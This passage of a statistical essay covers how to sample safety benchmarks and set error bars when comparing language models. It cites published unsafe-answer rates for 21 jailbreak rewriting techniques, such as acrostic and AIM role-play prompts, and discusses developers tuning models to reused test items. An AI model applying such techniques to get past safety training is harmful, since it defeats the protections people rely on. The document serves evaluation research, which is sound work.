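Real values of R² for safety gaps are hard to find, but they can be computed from C-SafeQA, a benchmark of Chinese prompts that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Who Judges the Judges?*. They ran Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 once on each of the same 9,415 prompts and released every answer with a label of safe, unsafe or disputed. Model judges assigned most of the labels, and three human experts checked samples of them. There are 538 plain prompts and 8,877 rewritten versions that use 21 techniques for getting around safety training. The files list the technique and hazard category for each rewritten prompt.

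In the published counts, the unsafe rate varies far more with the technique used to rewrite a prompt than with the prompt's hazard category. Averaged over the four models, the rate runs from 6% for prompts that forbid the model to refuse to 91% for prompts that hide the answer in an acrostic. These counts imply that technique explains about 22% of the variance in the safe and unsafe labels on rewritten prompts. The average rates for the seven hazard categories all lie between 18% and 24%, so category explains only about 0.2% of the variance if the categories are similar in size.

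Much of that 22% would cancel in a comparison. Since the four models average 91% on the acrostic prompts, no two of them can differ there by more than about 36 points. AIM, a role-play technique, is more useful for telling models apart. Kimi's unsafe rate on it is 59.6%, while the other three average about 10%, judging from the counts.

For the simplest feature, plain or rewritten, the published rates are enough to put limits on R².

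| Model | Unsafe on plain prompts | Unsafe on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12% | 13.65% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.93% | 11.68% |

The unsafe rates of Kimi and Qwen differ by 0.9 points on plain prompts and 18.4 points on rewritten ones. But only 6% of the prompts are plain, so whether a prompt is plain or rewritten explains at most 1.1% of the variance in the difference between these two models. If half the prompts were plain, it would explain between 4% and 9%, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. MiniMax and Qwen have similar unsafe rates to each other on both kinds of prompt, so even with half the prompts plain, it would explain less than 1% of the variance in their difference.

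Comparing Kimi with Qwen also hardly requires a better sampling method. Their overall gap is 17 points, and a simple random sample of 400 prompts would estimate it with a standard error of at most 3 points. MiniMax and Qwen are much closer, but this feature is useless for comparing them. Technique might work better, and anyone with the files can check by regressing the item-by-item difference on technique and category for each of the six pairs of models.

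### Different answers to the same prompt

So far we have assumed that each model gives one fixed answer per item. If a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, the variance formula has a second term.

Let pₖ and qₖ be the chances that A and B answer item k unsafely. Write W for the variance of pₖ − qₖ over the benchmark, and V for the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + qₖ(1 − qₖ), which is the combined noise from generating one answer with each model. If each model answers every sampled item m times, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

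((1 − n/N) × (1 − R²) × W + V/m)/n,

where R² is the share of W that the features explain. Balancing affects only the term with W. The factor 1 − n/N doesn't apply to V, because the answers would vary even if the evaluator ran the whole benchmark.

Miller published the version without balancing in 2024, as part of a formula for how many questions an evaluation needs. Miller recommended generating several answers per question when V is large. In Miller's example for a single model, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question then reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

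Wang later measured the two parts on real evaluations. When two models are compared on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions is typically less than half the standard error from generation. W is then at most a fifth of the total variance, so even perfect features would reduce the total standard error by only about 11%. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from generation, and perfect features would reduce the total by less than 2%. During training, developers most often compare closely related models like these.

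Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and refusals could be more stable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). When the judge could label an answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, 5 to 12% of prompts got different labels across seeds at temperature 0, and 13 to 24% did at temperature 1.

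When only full compliance counts as unsafe, 11.4% of prompts got both verdicts across the 20 runs, and on average 2.4% of a prompt's answers went against its majority verdict. These figures imply a generation variance of about 0.012 to 0.019 per model, or 0.024 to 0.038 for a pair. That is between a third and a little over half of the 0.0691 in the running example, where failures are about as common as in Larsen's data. The estimate is rough because the 20 runs also mix temperatures and include some inconsistency by the judge.

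Suppose V is 0.030 in the running example, which leaves 0.0391 for W, and the evaluator balances on the property that raises A-only failures.

| Items | Answers per item from each model | Simple random sampling | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.28 points | 1.25 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1.01 points | 0.98 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.50 points | 0.49 points |

With 400 items and one answer each, the standard error would still be 0.87 points even if the features predicted W perfectly. Collecting five answers per item helps more than this property does, but it costs five times as much, and the same 2,000 answers would reduce the standard error far more if they came from 2,000 different items. If every answer costs the same, repeating items makes sense only after the evaluator has run out of new ones.

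Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce generation noise, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can turn the noise into differences between items. In the example with evenly spread chances, always choosing the more likely answer removes the generation noise but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw this on the coding test CRUXEval, where the total variance was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but differences between items made up most of it at 0.2 and generation noise made up most of it at 0.8. Balancing could remove the extra variance between items only if the features predicted which answer each model leans towards on borderline items.

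### Errors by the grader

A grader that makes mistakes at random adds noise in much the same way. Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the two answers different labels in 0.4% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 and 3.6% of those from Qwen 2.5. Using more answers or more items averages out this noise, but not a mistake the grader makes consistently.

Yang and colleagues tested seven automatic safety judges on the answers to the rewritten prompts. The judge that found the most unsafe answers, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 63.5% of them and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the safe ones. If it had these error rates for both models in the running example, the measured gap would be multiplied by 0.635 − 0.124, or about half, and fall from 3 points to 1.5. False alarms would also create many disagreements unrelated to safety. If the judge's errors on the two models' answers were independent, the standard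 error would rise from 1.25 to 2.4 points, and the property that explained 3.9% of the variance in d would explain only 0.3%. Adversarial prompts are a hard test for a judge, and most of the seven did much better on the plain ones.

The judges' errors also depend on the kind of prompt. All seven judges missed most of the unsafe answers to acrostic prompts, and the median judge flagged 42% of the safe answers to prompts that split a request into fragments. A sample balanced on technique would contain the right share of each kind of prompt, but the estimate would be as biased as the judge's result on the full benchmark.

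In Larsen's study, two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They agreed on 89% of the answers, but the Llama judge labelled 5.6% as full compliance and the Claude judge 8.3%. That difference of 2.7 points is almost as large as the safety gap in the example. Using the same judge for both models removes most of this problem, provided the judge applies the same standard to both.

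In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tests ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, on data from Chatbot Arena. They contained the true value less and less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that the choice of judge had shifted. Balancing also narrows intervals, so it carries the same risk. Messing's remedy is to average over several judges and wordings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and finds that the judges are, on average, only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. With judges that poor, an evaluator would gain more from buying human labels than from balancing.

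### Choosing the best of 19 systems

Liu and colleagues found direct evidence in their human-evaluation study that better estimates for single models can make comparisons worse. With 250 human labels per system, quotas set from the automatic scores gave lower errors than proportional quotas for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The team then checked how often each method picked the best system and how many of the 171 pairs of systems it put in the wrong order.

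They also varied whether the systems shared questions. In the shared version, all 19 systems used one random ordering of the 1,000 questions, and each system's sample was the first questions in that ordering that fit its own strata and quotas. In the separate version, each system had its own ordering.

| Questions | Quotas | Pairs in the wrong order | Best system chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Proportional | 6.68% | 99.07% |
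| Shared | From scores | 6.83% | 97.21% |
| Separate | Proportional | 7.82% | 98.04% |
| Separate | From scores | 7.66% | 96.04% |

Sharing questions helped on both measures. The quotas that improved most single estimates made the choice of a winner less reliable, and the difference was larger with fewer labels. With 100 labels per system and shared questions, these quotas led to the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas.

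With shared questions, the average variance of the difference between two systems rose by 12%. About four fifths of the increase came from a loss of covariance: the errors for different systems moved together less, so less of the error cancelled. The choice of winner suffered mainly because the best system was one of the six whose own estimates got worse, and its mean squared error rose by 51%.

A balanced sample with equal inclusion probabilities avoids the loss of covariance, because every model answers the same items and no model has its own quotas. But the experiment suggests that a gain measured on single models may not carry over to a difference between two. The active-testing study by Liu and colleagues, for example, measured its gains on one model's score at a time and did not test differences between models.

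### Where balancing would help a comparison

Balancing helps most when two models have similar overall scores but different weaknesses. Gemma-7b and Mistral-7b, whose order on SORRY-Bench reversed when the prompts were in Malayalam, come close to this. In a benchmark with equal numbers of base and Malayalam prompts, one model would lead by 49 points on one set and the other model by 64 points on the other, so the overall gap would be 7.5 points. Language would explain 38 to 57% of the variance in d, and balancing on it would reduce the standard error by 22 to 34%. Stratifying by language would do just as well. The cube method becomes useful when the models differ on several such features at once.

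Frequent failures also help, because two models can disagree often only if at least one of them fails often. On C-SafeQA's plain prompts, even DeepSeek and Kimi, the two models with the highest unsafe rates, can't disagree on more than about 5% of items. On the rewritten prompts they could disagree on up to 55%. Balancing should therefore help very little when well-trained models are tested with direct requests, and is more likely to help when they are tested with many kinds of attacks.

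A graded harm score could raise R² further, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how close the model came to the other answer. Suppose two models' chances of an unsafe answer are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, with a correlation of 0.5. Features that explain half the variance in the difference between those chances would explain only a tenth of the variance in the difference between single yes-or-no answers. A score that tracked the chances closely would bring R² back towards a half, and averaging several answers per item would recover part of the loss.

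A severity score measures something else, though, and can change the result. Yang and colleagues also recorded how useful each unsafe answer would be in practice to someone with bad intentions. Illegal activities had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven hazard categories, at 18.3%, but the highest rate of unsafe answers with medium or high practical value, at 13.3%.

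## What error bar one reused item set can carry

An evaluator who balances a sample also has to report how precise the result is, and the usual formula no longer fits. For the gap between two models, that formula gives the variance as

(1 − n/N) × s²/n,

where s² is the variance of the item-by-item differences in the sample. It counts all the variation between items, including the part that balancing has removed from the estimate. If the features explain 10% of the variance in the running example, the true standard error is 1.18 points, but the formula still gives about 1.25. Its 95% intervals then contain the benchmark's gap about 96% of the time, and with an R² of 0.5 they would contain it more than 99% of the time. Such intervals are safe, but they are no narrower than they would have been without balancing.

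### An error bar from the residuals

Deville and Tillé (2005), in *Variance approximation under balanced sampling*, estimate the variance from residuals instead. The evaluator regresses the sampled differences on the balancing features. With equal inclusion probabilities, the estimated variance of the gap is then

(1 − n/N) × n/(n − p) × Σ eₖ²/n², summed over the n sampled items,

where eₖ is the residual for item k and p counts every balancing equation, including the one for sample size. If sample size is the only equation, this reduces to the usual formula.

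The factor n/(n − p) corrects for overfitting. The regression fits chance patterns in the sample, so on average its squared residuals are a fraction p/n smaller than those from a regression on the whole benchmark. The table shows the effect of omitting the factor with 400 items, assuming an R² of 0.1 for any number of features.

| Balancing equations (p) | n/(n − p) | Standard error without the factor | With the factor | True coverage of a "95%" interval without the factor |
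|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.026 | 1.17 points | 1.18 points | 94.7% |
| 40 | 1.111 | 1.12 points | 1.18 points | 93.7% |
| 100 | 1.333 | 1.02 points | 1.18 points | 91.0% |

Each added feature makes the estimated variance less stable, as Tillé warns, but the effect is small at this sample size. For normally distributed residuals, the typical error of the variance estimate rises from 7.2% with 10 equations to 8.2% with 100. It matters more that the two models disagree on only about 28 of the 400 items. Chance variation in that number gives the variance estimate a typical error of about 17%, even with no features.

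The formula also slightly understates the standard error when a model's answers vary from run to run, because the factor 1 − n/N should not apply to that noise. With the amount of noise assumed earlier, the standard error is about 2.5% too small. Leaving out the factor makes it about 3% too large, which is safer than making it too small.

Chevalier's *varDT* documents an R function that computes this estimator. Users can run some of the slow steps in advance, which helps when many models share one item set. An evaluator who also calibrates after the draw first has to pass the results through a companion function, `res_cal`.

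### Eight million pairs

The residual formula approximates the variance. The exact variance depends on πₖₗ, the probability that items k and l are both sampled, for every pair of items, and 4,000 items form about eight million pairs. Simple random sampling gives every pair the same probability, n(n − 1)/(N(N − 1)), but under the cube method the probability depends on every path the random walk could take, and Tillé and Wilhelm call these probabilities intractable.

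Deville and Tillé approximate the variance by assuming that the draw is as random as the balancing equations allow, which is like tossing a separate weighted coin for each item and keeping only the results that balance. If the estimated totals are also roughly normal before this selection, the variance depends only on the residuals. They tested several versions of the approximation on nine small populations of 8 to 60 units, searching for the outcome values that produced the largest errors. In these worst cases, estimates from the version with a simple correction for the number of features ranged from 20% too low to 26% too high. The best version was never off by more than 16%.

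A real draw may be much less random if the list has a fixed order. *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling* (Chauvet, 2012) analyzes the simplest case, in which sample size is the only constraint and the algorithm works through the list from top to bottom. With inclusion probabilities of 0.1, the algorithm selects exactly one item from each block of ten, so two items in the same block can never appear together.

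If the evaluator has sorted the list by past difficulty, drawing in that order works like very fine stratification and reduces the real error. The residual formula doesn't reflect this reduction, because sample size is the only feature in the regression. A fixed order can also make the error bar too narrow. In the eight-prompt example, one set of moves had almost twice the standard error that the residual formula gave. Chauvet notes that the French census sorts some addresses by number of dwellings before applying the cube method, which clearly violates the formula's assumptions. An evaluator should shuffle the list as part of the draw, and can add the sorting variable as a feature to keep the benefit of sorting.

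The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side also requires the estimate to be roughly normally distributed. Davezies and colleagues show that this holds in large samples when the cube method assigns people in trials. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) proves a weaker result, that the variance of an estimated average shrinks at least as fast as 1/n under the fast version of the algorithm. The proof may not cover the original version, where a single move can change every undecided item.

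### Following the random walk

An evaluator can estimate the pair probabilities by simulating many draws and counting how often each pair appears, but the errors are large relative to πₖₗ − πₖπₗ, the difference on which the variance depends. For a simple random sample of 400 items from 4,000, that difference is only about −0.00002. After 10,000 simulated draws, the estimated probability for a single pair still has a standard error of about 0.001, more than 40 times the size of the difference.

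Breidt and Chauvet (2011), in *Improved variance estimation for balanced samples drawn via the cube method*, make better use of each simulation. An item's final status, 1 or 0, equals its inclusion probability plus all the changes that the moves make to it. Each move changes the probability by zero on average, whatever happened before, which makes the walk a *martingale*. Products of changes from different moves therefore cancel on average, and only products within the same move remain. For a move along direction u with possible steps λ₁ and λ₂, the average product for items k and l is λ₁λ₂uₖuₗ. This gives

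πₖₗ − πₖπₗ ≈ the average, over simulated draws, of Σ λ₁λ₂uₖuₗ, summed over the moves.

In Tillé's four-item flight, the first move had entries of 1 for both of the first two items and two steps of 1/6, so it contributes 1/36 for that pair. The second move had entries of 2 and −1 and steps of 1/6 and 1/3, so it contributes −1/9. The final coin toss did not involve the first item, so the total is −1/12. Simple counting would record +3/4 for a draw that includes both items and −1/4 for any other draw, including this one, so its average takes many more draws to stabilize.

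The evaluator then puts the results into the standard variance estimator for a fixed sample size,

−½ ΣΣ (πₖₗ − πₖπₗ)/πₖₗ × (yₖ/πₖ − yₗ/πₗ)², summed over all k ≠ l in the sample.

The simulation uses only the features and inclusion probabilities, so one run works for every model that answers the same items. The simulation also includes the landing phase, which the residual formula leaves out.

The landing phase can have a large effect on the variance. In *On Variance Estimation for the French Master Sample*, Chauvet compared the two estimators on 1,235 small municipalities in Brittany, using a two-stage design modelled on French household surveys. In the first stage, which divides municipalities into census groups, the residual formula underestimated the variance by 13 to 36%, depending on the outcome. In the second stage, which selects areas, it underestimated the variance by 8 to 43%, with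 the largest errors where the features predicted the outcome best. The martingale estimator was within about 6% in every case.

This problem should be much smaller for a benchmark. Chauvet attributes the first-stage errors partly to the municipalities' very different sizes, since a few large ones left undecided can shift a total considerably. When outcomes are yes-or-no and inclusion probabilities are equal, no single item has such a large effect. With 20 equations, 400 items and an R² of 0.3, the earlier estimate of leftover imbalance implies that the residual formula misses only about 1% of the variance. With 100 equations it misses about 6%, which is enough to justify running the simulation.

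Neither estimator works well when the design allows very few samples. Taking every tenth item from a random start gives only ten possible samples of 400 items each, and about 90% of pairs can never appear together, so the standard estimator is biased. Tillé and Wilhelm add that estimates from such designs are rarely normally distributed. Hasler and colleagues' genetic algorithm also limits the number of possible samples, to at most N.

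Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, face a related difficulty. Their method tries to match the whole distribution of the features, not just their totals. It builds a collection of candidate samples, swaps items between them to improve the match, and picks one candidate at random. The inclusion probabilities are correct only when averaged over all the collections the method could build. Within a given collection, an item's chance of selection is the share of candidates that contain it. They can't guarantee that their variance estimator is unbiased or conservative, and they caution that a variance estimate that is right on average doesn't ensure the intended coverage.

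### One error for every comparison

If the evaluator drew a new set of items each time, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the two models' gap on the full benchmark. Once the evaluator keeps one set, the sampling error for any two models is a fixed, unknown number. Testing more models on the same 400 items does not reduce it. Chen and colleagues' intervals had the right coverage over 10,000 repeated experiments, but this does not guarantee the same coverage over 10,000 comparisons that reuse one set.

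If an evaluator compares 20 new models with the same older model on one item set, and that set happens to include too many prompts that the older model fails, all the new models tend to look safer than they are. When all the models are equally similar to each other, the errors of any two of these comparisons have a correlation of one half. On average, one of the 20 95% confidence intervals misses the true gap, whether or not the comparisons share an item set. But the chance that four or more miss is 1.6% with separate sets and about 8% with a shared set. Balancing removes only the part of the shared error that the features predict.

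Reuse also lets developers tune their models to the items. Suppose a model answers 8% of the benchmark unsafely, including 32 of the 400 sampled items. Its developer studies those failures and fixes 12 of them without changing any other answer. The measured rate drops to 5%, with an interval from 3% to 7%, but the true rate drops only to 7.7%. No sampling formula accounts for this error, because they all assume that an item's outcome does not depend on whether the item is in the sample.

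Developers can cause a milder form of this problem without looking at any prompts. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions of a model, any two of which disagree on 4% of items, and releases the one with the lowest unsafe rate on the set. On average, that version's measured unsafe rate will be about one percentage point below its true rate.

### Redrawing a set that looks wrong

If an evaluator inspects a balanced set and draws again because something seems off, such as too many prompts about one drug, the prompts that led to the redraw become less likely to be selected. This is rejective sampling based on the evaluator's judgment. The weights and both variance estimators then use inclusion probabilities that are no longer correct.

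Hasler and colleagues note that the altered probabilities can be estimated. The evaluator can do this by simulation, but only with a written rule that a computer can repeat, such as "redraw if any topic has more than ten prompts", not a vague sense that the set looks wrong. With 100,000 accepted draws, a simulation would estimate a probability of 0.1 to within about 1%. Adding the topic as a balancing feature before the draw is simpler. Publishing the feature list and the random seed in advance would also let others confirm that the evaluator kept the first draw.

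### Cutting the benchmark into panels

The French census rotates several balanced groups so that it doesn't rely on one sample. An evaluator can similarly use equal inclusion probabilities to split 4,000 prompts into ten balanced panels of 400. If the first panel contains a tenth of every feature's total, the remaining prompts are balanced too. The evaluator then selects each remaining prompt for the second panel with probability 1/9, each prompt left after that for the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Every prompt therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being in any given panel.

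In larger towns, according to Tillé, the census takes five separate balanced samples of 8% of the addresses, so 60% of addresses receive no visit in a five-year cycle. An evaluator could similarly draw five panels of 320 prompts and hold back the other 2,400 for later. Panels are harder to make with unequal inclusion probabilities, but Tillé describes a way to make two. The sampler doubles every inclusion probability, draws one large balanced sample, and splits it into two balanced halves. This requires all the original probabilities to be below one half.

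Rotating panels limits how much developers can gain from studying old items, but scores from different panels are not paired. If the evaluator tests model A on one panel and model B on the next, the standard error of the gap between their scores goes back up to about 1.7 points, compared with 1.25 when they share items. To keep the smaller error, the evaluator also has to test the older model on the new panel, which takes another 400 answers.

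Private panels can also reveal tuning. In the example of the 12 repaired answers, the model scores 5% on the public panel and should score about 8% on the others. With one private panel, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. With all nine private panels, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and the evidence is much stronger.

The spread of results across panels provides a check on the error bar. If an evaluator has run two models on all ten panels, the estimated variance for a single panel is

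(1/10) Σ (ĝⱼ − g)², summed over the ten panels,

where ĝⱼ is the gap on panel j and g is the gap on the whole benchmark. This needs no pair probabilities and includes the landing phase. But ten panels give only a rough answer. The true standard error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one, a range too wide to reveal the effect of an R² of 0.1. An evaluator with complete results for a few older models can do better by having a computer cut the benchmark into panels thousands of times, then comparing the average spread with the residual formula.

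### An error bar for the wider gap

All these error bars describe the gap on the benchmark's own 4,000 prompts. An error bar for the wider gap also has to treat those prompts as a random sample of everything users might ask. Chauvet handles the two stages of the French design by adding the variance from each, and the same reasoning applies to a benchmark. With f = n/N, the total variance is approximately

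(1 − f)(1 − R²)S²/n + S²/N.

The first term is the error from running only n of the N items, and balancing reduces it. The second is the benchmark's own error, which keeps the full variance S² because nobody balanced the benchmark against the wider set of prompts. The sum equals

(S²/n) × (1 − (1 − f)R²).

With f = 0.1 and an R² of 0.5, balancing therefore reduces the variance by 45% instead of 50%. The reduction shrinks as the sample includes more of the benchmark, which the table shows for the running example.

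| Items run (n) | f | Standard error of the wider gap, simple random sampling | Balanced, R² = 0.5 | Reduction in variance, R² = 0.5 | Reduction in variance, R² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.1 | 1.31 points | 0.97 points | 45% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.83 points | 0.66 points | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.59 points | 0.51 points | 25% | 5% |
| 3,600 | 0.9 | 0.44 points | 0.43 points | 5% | 1% |
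| 4,000 | 1 | 0.42 points | 0.42 points | 0% | 0% |

The evaluator computes this error bar from a balanced sample by adding s²/N to the residual variance estimate, where s² is the ordinary variance of the sampled differences. For 400 items and an R² of 0.1, the standard error rises from 1.18 points for the gap on the benchmark itself to 1.25 points for the gap on the wider population of items.

The second term is too small if the benchmark's prompts are not independent. SORRY-Bench's 9,240 prompts are 21 versions each of 440 base prompts. With the variance in the running example, 9,240 independent prompts would leave a standard error of 0.27 points in the wider gap even after a full run. If all 21 versions of a base prompt always produced the same result, the benchmark would be equivalent to only 440 independent prompts, and the standard error would be 1.25 points. Rotating panels would not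 reduce this error, because every panel comes from the same 440 base prompts.
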